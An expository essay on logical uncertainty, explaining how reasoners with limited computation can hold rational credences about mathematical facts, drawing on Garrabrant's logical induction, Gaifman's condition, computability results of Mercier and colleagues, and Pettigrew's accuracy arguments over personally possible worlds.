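# Rational credence about mathematical and logical facts for reasoners with limited computation

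## What does it mean to be uncertain about a mathematical fact?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty that more thinking or computing could remove without any new observation. Someone who knows the rules of multiplication but has not yet multiplied two long numbers is logically uncertain about their product. A programmer who has read every line of a program but still cannot tell whether it will crash is also logically uncertain. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Researchers who study logical uncertainty try to determine which credences are reasonable before a reasoner has worked out the answer. The standard theory of rational credence does not allow for logical uncertainty, because a reasoner who fully obeyed the axioms of probability would already be certain of every theorem.

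Mathematicians have credences about statements they have neither proved nor disproved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) write in *Logical Induction* that Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between primes tempted them to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They knew of no principled way to decide by how much. Other credences are easier to quantify. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, suggests a credence of about 1/ln N that a large number N is prime, before any tests for divisibility, because roughly that fraction of numbers of that size are prime. For a 100-digit number, this is about 1 in 230. If the reasoner then considers the last digit, which was visible all along, and sees that it is 7, they can rule out divisibility by 2 and 5, and thinking alone has raised the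 credence to about 1 in 92.

### An unknown input and an unfinished computation

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish empirical from logical uncertainty with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which program the computer runs but not what it will output. If the input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and thinking cannot reveal how the coin fell. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and the observer has not done the calculation, the uncertainty is logical, and thought alone can and should change the observer's mind. Most practical problems involve both kinds. For example, an engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold may not know the loads and may not have solved the equations.

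Whether a fact is logically uncertain depends on the reasoner and how long they have to work it out. The millionth digit of π has never changed, but nobody could compute it in 1950, and a laptop can now do so in moments.

Three cases show how varied the problem is. One is a very distant digit of π, such as Yuan's example, the 10^100th. Most people would give a credence of about 1/10 to its being a 7. Nothing about the digit is random, though, and when Yuan wrote, nobody had proved even that the ten digits turn up equally often in π in the long run. (Such a proof would not settle this particular digit anyway.)

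Another is a claim about all the outputs of a program. Suppose a program accepts any whole number and always halts with a whole number as its answer, and we want to know whether it ever returns a value outside the range 0 to 9. A million runs without such a value are some evidence that it never does. A single such value would prove that it does, but if there is none, no number of runs can prove that, and certainty requires a proof about the program. By contrast, a long enough calculation would settle the distant digit either way.

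The last case is the reasoner's own future answer. Suppose the reasoner is a program, and someone asks what credence it will report tomorrow for the distant digit of π. Given its code and inputs, that answer is a mathematical fact, just as the digit is. The obvious way to find out is to run the program, which takes until tomorrow. But unlike with the digit, today's prediction may be one of the inputs to tomorrow's answer, so the credence can affect the fact it is about.

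### Proof, computation and calibration

A formal theory consists of a language with an exact grammar, a set of starting sentences called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving one sentence from others. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or derived from earlier sentences by one of the rules. The last sentence of a proof is called a theorem. A computer can check a proof line by line.

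Peano arithmetic is the usual formal theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction, which says that if zero has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. Whenever a program halts with some output, Peano arithmetic has a proof that it does, which is in effect a transcript of the run. So the theory either proves or refutes any claim about a particular digit of π, although the proof may be far too long for anyone to write down.

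A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n² steps, so it qualifies. Computer scientists treat polynomial time as a rough standard of what is feasible, and "efficiently computable" here means computable in polynomial time. The length of the input matters for the distant digit of π because writing the number 10^100 takes only 101 digits, while the standard ways of computing the 10^100th digit take more than 10^100 steps.

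A reasoner is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. For example, about 30% of the claims it gives a credence of 0.3 should be true. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that if 80% of them are true, the reasoner is not very reliable. But a reasoner can be calibrated without knowing much. Someone who gives a credence of 1/10 to "this digit is a 7" for each of the first million digits of π will be close to calibrated, and so will someone who has looked up the digits and gives every claim 0 or 1.

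### Why the axioms require certainty

The axioms of probability are short. Write Pr(A) for a reasoner's credence in A.

1. Pr(A) is never less than 0.
2. If A is a logical truth, Pr(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B).

The axioms also imply that credence in a claim may not exceed credence in any of its consequences. If A implies B, then B can be true in two incompatible ways, with A or without it. By the third axiom, Pr(B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A), and by the first axiom the last term is at least 0, so Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). This rule is sensible in everyday cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who breaks it by being more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five.

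In mathematics, the same rule rules out a credence of 1/10 in the claim φ that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Suppose φ is true. Then "1+1=2" implies φ, since no consistent account of arithmetic makes the first true and the second false. A reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, so the credence in φ has to be 0.

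Anyone who is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic must give φ credence 1, even though φ is a truth of arithmetic and the second probability axiom covers only truths of pure logic. A proof of φ uses only finitely many of the Peano axioms, and "if these axioms hold, then φ" is a truth of pure logic, so it gets credence 1. Since the axioms also get credence 1, φ must too.

An even weaker standard requires certainty only about tautologies, the sentences that are true purely because of how "and", "or", "not" and "if" combine, but this is still demanding. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, imagines a first-year student who sees the formula "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p" and starts to write out its truth table, which lists every way for p and q to be true or false. The formula is a tautology, but the student is surely not irrational to be unsure of it until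 all four rows are complete. For a formula with 300 letters instead of two, the table would have about 10^90 rows.

The student fails to meet the standard that philosophers call logical omniscience, which requires certainty of every logical truth and credences that respect every logical implication. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the statistician I. J. Good observed that it is natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to give a probability of about 1/10 to the claim that the millionth figure of π is a 7, although the theory allows only 0 or 1. Good thought the matter had practical importance, because applied mathematicians and chess players often save time by treating a theorem as true when it seems very likely. In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that to comply with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even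 if the computation cost more than the prize.

Good also proposed a repair. The standard theory gives equivalent claims the same probability; Good's version does so only once "you" have seen that they are equivalent. Reasonable credences can then become unreasonable when a proof is found. This permits a credence of 1/10 for the digit, but it also permits 9/10. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this difficulty against later proposals of the same type, which relax the rule until a proof is found but leave unspecified what the credence should be before then.

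### The case for the axioms

There are two well-known arguments against responding by dropping the probability axioms. A reasoner with a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation illustrates both.

The first argument is about betting, and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A credence of 0.6 in a claim makes $0.60 a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. A reasoner with credence 0.6 in both a claim and its negation should therefore be willing to pay $0.60 for a bet on the claim and another $0.60 for a bet on its negation. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so the reasoner spends $1.20 to get back $1 and loses 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, which are each acceptable by the reasoner's own credences but together lose money in every world considered. De Finetti showed that any credences that violate the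 axioms are open to a Dutch book. Conversely, credences that obey the axioms are not open to one, given suitable limits on the bets.

The loss is only potential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the reasoner can decline to bet, and that a generous bookmaker could reverse the bets and hand over a sure gain. The Dutch book is better read as exposing a fault in the credences themselves, which put a total value of $1.20 on a package of bets that is certain to pay $1.

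The second argument, due to the philosopher James Joyce, is based on how far the credences are from the truth instead of on money. One measure of this is squared error, which counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0 and adds up the squared differences between these values and the credences. If the claim is true, the reasoner's credences of 0.6 in the claim and 0.6 in its negation have an error of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it is false, the two terms swap and the total is the same. Credences of one half each would have an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The reasoner can therefore see that these credences are closer to the truth without knowing whether the claim is true, which is called accuracy dominance. For squared error and a broad family of similar measures, the credences that are not dominated in this way are exactly those that obey the axioms.

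The choice of error measure matters because, under some measures, a reasoner expects to score better by misreporting its credence. Squared error avoids this because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a reasoner expects a lower error from reporting its actual credence than from reporting any other number. If its credence is p and it reports x, its expected error is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which equals (x − p)² + p(1 − p) and is smallest when x = p. Absolute error, the plain distance from the truth, lacks this property. A reasoner with credence 0.1 that the digit is a 7 would expect an absolute error of 0.18 from reporting 0.1 but only 0.10 from reporting 0, so it would do better to feign certainty that the digit is not a 7.

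Both arguments also apply to φ, which we again suppose is true. If we consider only worlds where arithmetic holds, φ is true in all of them. A reasoner with a credence of 0.1 in φ would sell for 10 cents a bet that is certain to pay $1, losing 90 cents in every such world. The squared error would be 0.81 in each of them, compared with 0 for a reasoner certain of φ. In theory this is the same fault as the pair of 0.6s, but in practice it is much harder to detect. The reasoner can detect the earlier fault by adding two numbers. Detecting this one requires computing the digit, and until someone does, neither the reasoner nor the bookmaker can tell which side of the bet will lose.

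A credence of 1/10 in φ is certain to violate the axioms, while a blind guess of 0 will probably satisfy them, since most digits are not 7s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which someone must post odds on a claim known to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Only an extreme answer has any chance of avoiding the Dutch book, yet a moderate one may fit the evidence better. Expected squared error, calculated with the reasoner's own probabilities, favors the moderate credence in φ, since it is 0.09 for a credence of 1/10 and 0.10 for a credence of 0. So the problem seems to come less from the idea of accuracy than from the choice of which worlds to count. Pettigrew, following the philosopher Ian Hacking, would count every world that the reasoner has not yet ruled out, including logically impossible ones.

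### Ignorance of facts or of words?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is ever uncertain about a necessary truth. On one influential view, believing something means ruling out ways the world might have been. A necessary truth rules out none, so no one can be ignorant of it. What looks like ignorance of mathematics must then be ignorance of something else, most plausibly of what some words mean.

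In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz shows that apparent uncertainty about a mathematical fact is sometimes uncertainty about what words mean. Someone walking around in a T-shirt may say "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit" while being quite sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature. This person knows how warm it is and is unsure only about the Fahrenheit scale. Likewise, someone who wonders whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces may just not know the word.

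The distant digit does not fit this pattern. A person can know what "digit" and "π" mean, understand decimal notation, and be able to write a correct program for the calculation, yet have no idea whether the 10^100th digit is a 7. This person knows the meanings of all the words in "the 10^100th digit of π", and those meanings, together with arithmetic, determine which number the phrase picks out. A defender of the objection can correctly say that the person does not know which number that is. But this is a failure to draw a consequence from things the person already knows, which is what the objection was supposed to explain away.

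Schwarz agrees that many cases resist the treatment, and gives a chess example that has little to do with words. A poor player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Afterwards a friend goes through the possible replies one at a time but tells the player nothing new, since the player already knew how the bishop moves and which squares were open. The player had all the information but had not put it together. Schwarz concludes that the player lacked access to the information rather than the information itself, and therefore doubts that spreading credence over impossible worlds helps. It is hard to say what an impossible world in which the move was safe would be like, since the player knew that the bishop could move.

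This is a persuasive account of what goes on in the player's head, but we can't use it to work out how much the player should stake on the move before the friend has finished explaining, or how much anyone should pay for a bet on the distant digit. Answering those questions requires a numerical credence in a sentence, and they arise whether someone lacks the relevant knowledge or has it but can't access it.

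## Can any computer program have fully coherent credences about arithmetic?

No computer program can have fully coherent credences about arithmetic, even with unlimited time for each sentence, because Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what any program can work out about the whole numbers. A student who is unsure of a tautology, by contrast, falls short of logical omniscience for lack of time. A program can keep revising its credences so that they approach coherent ones in the limit, though in general it cannot compute how close they are.

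### Putnam's two demands

In the mid-twentieth century, Rudolf Carnap and other philosophers tried to build an inductive logic, a system of probabilities for the sentences of a formal language from which one could calculate how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Carnap's languages were very simple. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, describe them as having names for individual things and a few predicates, such as "is red", but no way to say "all" or "some". Putnam (1956), in *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages*, took up the common criticism that it might be impossible to extend the approach to the languages empirical science needs.

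Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find two demands in Putnam's writings. The language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities should be accessible to whoever wants to use them. Scientific hypotheses involve numbers, so the language has to include at least arithmetic. Since Putnam thought of an inductive logic as the design for a "learning machine", a program should ideally be able to compute the probabilities. Given any sentence and any margin of error, such a program eventually halts with a number within that margin of the right credence.

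### The Gaifman condition

A language that includes arithmetic can make claims about infinitely many numbers at once. In 1964, the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed a rule for relating credence in such a claim to credences about particular numbers. The Gaifman condition is

Pr(some number has F) = the limit, as n grows, of Pr(at least one of the first n numbers has F).

Equivalently, the probability that every number has F is the limit of the probabilities that the first n numbers all have F.

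Consider again the program that always halts but might return a value outside 0 to 9, and call an input bad if it produces such a value. Suppose a reasoner's credence that there is a bad input among the first n rises toward 0.3 as n grows. The Gaifman condition then requires the credence that there is a bad input anywhere to be 0.3. If it were 0.4, the extra 0.1 would be credence in a bad input that is not among the first n for any n, which is impossible because every ordinary whole number is among the first n once n is large enough.

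The Gaifman condition also matters for learning from experience. Let A be the claim that no input is bad, and let E be the claim that none of the first n inputs is bad. The credence in A given E is Pr(A and E)/Pr(E), which equals Pr(A)/Pr(E) because A implies E. If Pr(A) is 0.7 and Pr(E) falls toward 0.7 as n grows, this ratio approaches 1, so a long enough run of good inputs makes the reasoner nearly certain of A. If Pr(E) never falls below 0.8, the ratio never exceeds 0.875. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) proves that, in general, instances can push credence in a universal claim toward 1 exactly when the claim starts with a positive credence and satisfies the Gaifman condition.

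### Why the condition forces credences to equal truth

If a coherent reasoner is certain of the Peano axioms and satisfies the Gaifman condition, its credence that a bad input exists must match the truth, whether or not anyone can prove it. As with a digit of π, Peano arithmetic proves or refutes the claim that input 5 is bad, so a coherent credence in it must be 0 or 1. The same is true of the claim that there is a bad input among the first n. As n grows, the credence in that claim either stays at 0 forever or jumps to 1 at the first bad input and stays there. Its limit is therefore 1 if a bad input exists and 0 if none does, and the Gaifman condition requires the reasoner's credence that a bad input exists to equal this limit.

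The same argument works for more complicated claims. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is the claim that for every number N there is a pair of twin primes above N. We have just seen that, for any particular N, the credence that such a pair exists must be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Applying the Gaifman condition again, this time to N, gives the same result for the whole conjecture. Mercier and colleagues extend the argument to any nesting of "for every" and "there is", and conclude that the credence in every sentence of arithmetic is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

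Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. The proof gives every sentence a code number, so that formulas about numbers can describe sentences. If a formula picked out exactly the codes of the true sentences, one could use it to write a sentence that is true exactly when its code is not among them, which is a contradiction. Arithmetic can also describe how any program works. If a program computed the reasoner's credences, the formula "x is the code of a sentence with credence 1" would define truth, so there is no such program.

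Gaifman and Snir knew this, and measured the complexity of a probability function only by its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "toss 13 lands heads", and on combinations of these. Those values determine all the others and are often easy to compute. For independent tosses of a coin with a known bias, for example, one multiplies the probabilities of the individual outcomes. Mercier and colleagues object that this measure leaves out the sentences that were the reason for including arithmetic. Gaifman and Snir's choice seems reasonable for a scientist who treats mathematics as settled background, but it doesn't help someone who is uncertain about the mathematics.

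### Provability instead of truth

Mercier and colleagues show that the Gaifman condition follows from the assumption that the numbers are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on in every world considered, so dropping the condition alone is not enough. They also drop this assumption and replace truth with provability. Their reasoner gives credence 1 to whatever Peano arithmetic proves, and its credence in "A or B" is the sum of its credences in A and B whenever Peano arithmetic proves that A and B can't both hold. From here on, "coherent" means coherent in this sense.

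The worlds are now all those in which the Peano axioms hold. Some of them contain "nonstandard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number and which the axioms cannot rule out. In such a world, a nonstandard number may be a bad input even if no ordinary number is. A reasoner can therefore be certain of every instance of a universal claim and still coherently doubt the claim.

Credences that are coherent in this weaker sense can be defined in arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues use the following construction, which goes back to the logicians Adolf Lindenbaum and Solomon Feferman.

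1. List all the sentences of the language in a fixed order, and start a collection that contains the theorems of Peano arithmetic.
2. Take the next sentence on the list. If the collection so far refutes it, add its negation. Otherwise add the sentence itself.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The result is a collection of sentences that forms a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. For each sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation, and no contradiction follows from it. A reasoner who assigns credence 1 to every sentence in the collection and 0 to every other is coherent, but is certain about everything, so evidence can never change its mind. Mercier and colleagues get more useful credences by running the construction several times from different empirical assumptions and taking a weighted average of the results.

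Step 2 depends on whether a refutation exists, and no program can determine this in every case. But a program can assume that there is no refutation until it finds one, then reverse its choice and reconsider the sentences further down the list. The choice about the first sentence changes at most once, and the choices about the first n sentences change at most 2^n − 1 times in total, so each choice eventually settles. A quantity is computable in the limit if some program produces an endless series of guesses that converges to it, as this program does.

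The last change to a guess may come at any time. Mercier and colleagues contrast this with statistics, where estimates from large samples also reach the truth only in the limit, but we can calculate how fast the error shrinks. They conclude that credences computable only in the limit are of no use to finite reasoners. This seems too strong for some individual sentences. Once the program has finished calculating a digit of π, for instance, its credence about that digit is guaranteed to be final. But there is no such guarantee for a sentence that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes.

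### Why nothing simpler will do

For coherent credences, producing lower bounds ("the credence is at least 0.3") that converge to each credence is no easier than computing the credences themselves, although in general it is a weaker requirement, between full computability and computability in the limit. The credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other, and together the bounds would let a program compute both credences to any accuracy.

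Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can have fully coherent credences about arithmetic. If one could, a second program could use it to build a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, one sentence at a time, and no program can build such an extension. Suppose the second program has already chosen some sentences, the credence in their conjunction C is 0.2, and the next sentence on the list is φ. The credences in "C and φ" and "C and not φ" add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. The second program computes both to within 0.04. At least one result will be 0.06 or more, which guarantees that the true credence is positive, and the program adds φ or "not φ" accordingly. It continues down the list, computing more precisely as the credence in the conjunction shrinks.

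The chosen sentences never conflict with Peano arithmetic or with one another, since every finite group of them has a positive credence and anything that Peano arithmetic refutes has credence 0. They also include every theorem, because the negation of a theorem has credence 0 and the program never chooses it. The second program can therefore tell whether any given sentence belongs to a particular complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. But by Gödel's theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser, any consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted. So no program can compute coherent credences about arithmetic.

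Coherent credences must give 1 to every theorem, but they may also give 1 to sentences that are not theorems. A program could therefore have coherent credences without its credence-1 sentences showing which sentences are provable. This is why the fact that no program can determine which sentences are theorems is not enough to rule out coherent credences, and the longer proof is needed.

### Learning universal claims from their instances

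Hutter and colleagues kept the Gaifman condition but gave up computability. They wanted a prior, meaning a set of credences held before any evidence, that could learn every universal claim from its instances. They therefore added a second condition, named after the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, which requires positive credence in every sentence that holds in at least one world of a suitable kind, roughly one in which whatever differs can be told apart using names. They prove that some prior meets both conditions, and that a prior can learn all universal claims that hold in such a world if and only if it meets both.

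A reasoner who satisfies the Gaifman condition can't also give positive credence to every consistent sentence. Suppose no input to the program is bad, and the basic axioms of arithmetic prove this for each input separately but don't prove the universal claim. Then "the basic axioms hold and some input is bad" is consistent, but a reasoner who satisfies the Gaifman condition must give it credence 0.

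If a prior of this kind assigns probability 1 to the Peano axioms, it also assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. These credences describe what perfect learning would achieve, but no program can compute them, even as the limit of successive approximations. Any credences computable in that way would be definable in arithmetic, and Tarski's theorem shows that arithmetical truth is not.

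A more modest goal is to learn only those universal claims whose instances a program can check, such as "no input is bad". Logicians call these Π1 sentences. The twin prime conjecture is a Π2 sentence, because it has the form "for every x there is a y such that...". Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this goal in 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), they found that if a computable reasoner has some plausible coherence properties and its credence in every true Π1 sentence approaches 1, it will end up with arbitrarily low credences in some short, true Π2 sentences.

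Garrabrant and colleagues state the conflict in terms of four properties one would want in a reasoner:

- Computable approximability: a program assigns the credences and refines them over time.
- Coherence in the limit: the credences that the program approaches obey the probability axioms.
- Non-dogmatism: credences do not get stuck at 0 or 1 for sentences without a proof or disproof.
- Gaifman inductivity: as the reasoner sees more and more of the instances of a true Π1 sentence, its credence in the sentence approaches 1.

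No reasoner can combine computable approximability, full coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity. Sawin and Demski showed that a non-dogmatic reasoner cannot combine computable approximability and Gaifman inductivity with even a very weak form of coherence in the limit.

The conflict with full coherence follows from extending the earlier proof to programs with access to a device that correctly answers whether any given program ever halts. A program with this device could calculate any credence that is computable in the limit. If those credences were coherent and gave 1 to all true Π1 sentences, the program could build a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic that contained all of these sentences. But Gödel's argument also applies to programs with the device, and shows that none of them can build such an extension.

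### What a program can give up

One option is to use a less expressive language. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) studies reasoners with computable credences about streams of data, such as an endless series of coin tosses. These reasoners are guaranteed to converge to the truth on exactly the algorithmically random streams, which are those that are typical by every test of a certain computable kind. But this framework is not designed for mathematical conjectures. Within arithmetic, one could keep only sentences that can be checked by searching up to a stated bound, such as "some input below a million is bad", but Mercier and colleagues reject this as a "draconian restriction".

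A program with credences about every sentence of arithmetic must be incoherent at every finite time, because its credences on any given day are computable and no computable credences about all of arithmetic are coherent. Its credences can still approach a coherent limit. Suppose that on the first day the program has credence 0.6 that a calculation on input 7 returns 0 and credence 0.6 that the calculation returns 1. When the program notices that both can't be true, it lowers each credence to 0.5, and after running the calculation, it changes them to 1 and 0. The program can eventually repair any particular conflict this way, but on every day there are others it has not yet found.

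A program whose credences become coherent in the limit also has to give up Gaifman inductivity. Logical inductors, which Garrabrant and colleagues define using market prices, are coherent in the limit but not Gaifman inductive. Such a reasoner might become certain that each input is good while its credence that all of them are good settles at 0.95. This makes no difference to someone who will only ever use finitely many inputs, since the credence that all of those are good still approaches 1. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to know whether the universal claim is true.

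Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement on its own. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could satisfy it and still, until the calculation finishes, be certain both that a program returns 0 on input 7 and that it returns 1. Mercier and colleagues suggest seeking a middle ground by assigning credences to impossible worlds, which need not respect every consequence of what the reasoner already accepts.

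## What does accuracy require of someone who does not know all of logic?

Accuracy requires a reasoner's credences to be coherent relative to the worlds they have not yet ruled out, which may include logically impossible worlds. Someone can therefore be unsure of a tautology without being irrational. But many credences in an unproved mathematical claim meet this requirement, and accuracy dominance gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

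### Which worlds count

The conclusion of an accuracy argument depends on which worlds we count. Hacking noticed this about Dutch book arguments in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), and Pettigrew extends the point to accuracy. If we count only logically possible worlds, a reasoner can avoid a Dutch book only by obeying the probability axioms. If we also count some impossible worlds, the bookmaker's bets have to make a profit in those too, so fewer sets of credences are open to a Dutch book.

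Pettigrew argues for a broad set of worlds by showing that narrower sets are too strict. If only the actual world counted, anyone whose credences could be more accurate would be irrational, including someone who gives credence 1/2 to heads when they have not seen how a coin landed. Counting all the worlds that are really possible, but no others, is still too strict. The activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, so Carmichael could not have been a protégé of Ella Baker unless Ture was too. But someone who does not know that they are the same man can reasonably leave open that only one of them was. Pettigrew takes the same view of someone who has not reasoned long enough to rule out a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many primes.

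Dethier (2022) makes a related point about what the accuracy argument assumes, since it is supposed to rest on the value of truth alone. A concern for truth alone gives no reason to exclude worlds that break the laws of logic while keeping worlds where water is not H2O, because "water is H2O" is necessarily true, just as a tautology is.

Pettigrew proposes that the worlds that count are the personally possible ones, those the reasoner has not yet ruled out by experience, reasoning or any other means. Seeing a goat rules out every world in which no goat is there, and completing the truth table of a tautology rules out every world in which the formula is false.

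A world here is just an assignment of "true" or "false" to each claim in which the reasoner has a credence. This partly answers Schwarz's complaint that it is hard to say what an impossible world would be like. The mathematics uses only these truth values, though they may poorly describe what goes on in a confused chess player's head.

### Undominated credences are weighted averages

Suppose a reasoner has credences in finitely many claims. We can write each personally possible world as a row of numbers, with 1 for each true claim and 0 for each false one. The reasoner's credences are undominated exactly when they are a weighted average of these rows, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. De Finetti proved this for squared error, and Joel Predd and colleagues generalized it in 2009.

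The general theorem covers every measure of inaccuracy that adds up a separate score for each credence, as long as the score is strictly proper and changes continuously with the credence. Examples include squared error and the logarithmic score, which is −ln p when the reasoner gave credence p to the answer that turns out to be right. Absolute error is not covered because it is not strictly proper. The same weighted averages are exactly the credences that avoid a Dutch book over the personally possible worlds, so the two arguments still have the same conclusion.

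For squared error, the theorem has a geometric explanation. Credences in three claims are the coordinates of a point in a cube, and each world is a corner of the cube. The squared error in a world is the squared distance from the point to that corner. The weighted averages of the corners the reasoner has not ruled out fill a shape. If the point lies outside the shape, moving it to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to all of those corners. If it lies in the shape, any move takes it further from at least one of them.

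The reasoner with credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation fails this test if they know that one is the negation of the other, because the only possible rows are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every weighted average of these adds up to 1, not 1.2. If the second claim is a long formula and the reasoner has not noticed that it is equivalent to the negation of the first, the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) are also possible. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on these two rows give credences of 0.6 and 0.6, so these credences are acceptable for this reasoner, though irrational for someone who knows how the claims are related.

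### From eight worlds to three

Pettigrew's main example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". At first the reasoner has not looked at how C is built. The reasoner then learns what C means, and later that A and B cannot both be true.

| What the reasoner has learned | Worlds left (truth values of A, B, C) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All eight | Any credences from 0 to 1 |
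| C means "A or B" | 111, 101, 011, 000 | Pr(C) is at least Pr(A), at least Pr(B), and at most Pr(A) + Pr(B) |
| A and B exclude each other | 101, 011, 000 | Pr(C) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) |

Suppose C means "A or B", but the reasoner doesn't know this and starts with credences of 0.5 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.3 in C. Nothing is wrong with these credences while all eight worlds are open, even though the reasoner is more confident of A than of C, which follows from A. Once the reasoner knows what C means, a credence of 0.4 in all three sentences is closer to the truth in each of the four remaining worlds. The squared error falls from 1.10 to 1.08 if A and B are both true, from 0.90 to 0.88 if only A is, from 1.10 to 0.88 if only B is, and from 0.50 to 0.48 if neither is.

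Before the reasoner knew what C means, they also had to consider a world in which A is true but B and C are false. The original credences do better in that world, with an error of 0.50 against 0.68. This logically impossible world is one of those that kept the original credences from being dominated.

The new credences of 0.4 in each of A, B and "A or B" are acceptable only until the reasoner learns that A and B exclude each other. The credence in "A or B" must then equal the sum of the other two. Credences of 4/15, 4/15 and 8/15 meet this condition and are closer to the truth in all three remaining worlds. As a reasoner rules out more worlds, the ordinary probability axioms gradually come to apply. Someone who has ruled out every logically impossible world, and no others, must obey all of them.

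### Two ways of learning logic

When a reasoner becomes certain of a claim E in which they already had a credence, the standard rule is conditionalization, which sets the new credence in X to the old value of Pr(X and E)/Pr(E). This explains why the credence that a 100-digit number is prime rose from 1/230 to 1/92 in the earlier example, after the reasoner learned that the number is divisible by neither 2 nor 5. About 4/10 of whole numbers meet that condition, and 1/230 divided by 4/10 is 1/92.

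The step from eight worlds to four is a different kind of learning, because it rules out worlds directly. None of the sentences A, B and C is true in exactly the four remaining worlds, so the reasoner had not assigned a credence to what they just learned. Adding a fourth sentence D, "C is true exactly when A or B is", doesn't help. A reasoner who does not yet understand D has sixteen worlds to consider, and in some of them D and A are true but C is false. To learn what D means, the reasoner would again have to rule out worlds directly.

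Pettigrew's rule for both kinds of learning is superconditioning, which requires a reasoner to behave as if they had a credence in each personally possible world and conditioned on what they learned. A plan specifies new credences for each thing the reasoner might learn. It is a superconditioning plan if a single set of weights on the personally possible worlds produces both the old credences and all the planned ones. The old credences must be the weighted average over all the worlds, and the planned credences for each outcome must be the weighted average over the worlds that would remain, after scaling up their weights to add up to 1.

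To see how this works, suppose the reasoner knows that C means "A or B" and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. They are about to find out whether A and B are both true. Pettigrew gives the four worlds these weights:

- A and B both true: 2/12
- only A true: 1/12
- only B true: 6/12
- neither true: 3/12

These weights reproduce the old credences: 2/12 + 1/12 = 1/4 for A, 2/12 + 6/12 = 2/3 for B, and 2/12 + 1/12 + 6/12 = 3/4 for C. If A and B both turn out to be true, all three credences become 1. If they are not both true, the remaining weights sum to 10/12, and dividing by this gives 1/10 for A, 6/10 for B and 7/10 for C.

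A reasoner with a different plan can be made to lose money whatever is true. Suppose that on learning that A and B are not both true, they plan to adopt credences of 1/4 in A, 1/2 in B and 3/4 in C, which look acceptable because 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. A bookmaker who knows the plan first trades at the reasoner's current prices. The reasoner sells a bet that pays $48 if C is true, for $36, and a bet that pays $12 if A is true, for $3. They also buy a bet that pays $48 if B is true, for $32, which leaves them $7 ahead. If A and B are both true, the reasoner pays out $60 and collects $48, and so loses $5 overall. If they instead learn that A and B are not both true, the bookmaker sells them a bet that pays $60 if A is true, for $15, which is the price set by their new credence. They then lose $8 in each of the three remaining worlds.

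A parallel result holds for accuracy. Suppose we measure the total inaccuracy of a set of old credences and a plan for updating them by adding the inaccuracy of the old credences to that of the new ones. Then the combination is undominated exactly when the plan is a superconditioning plan.

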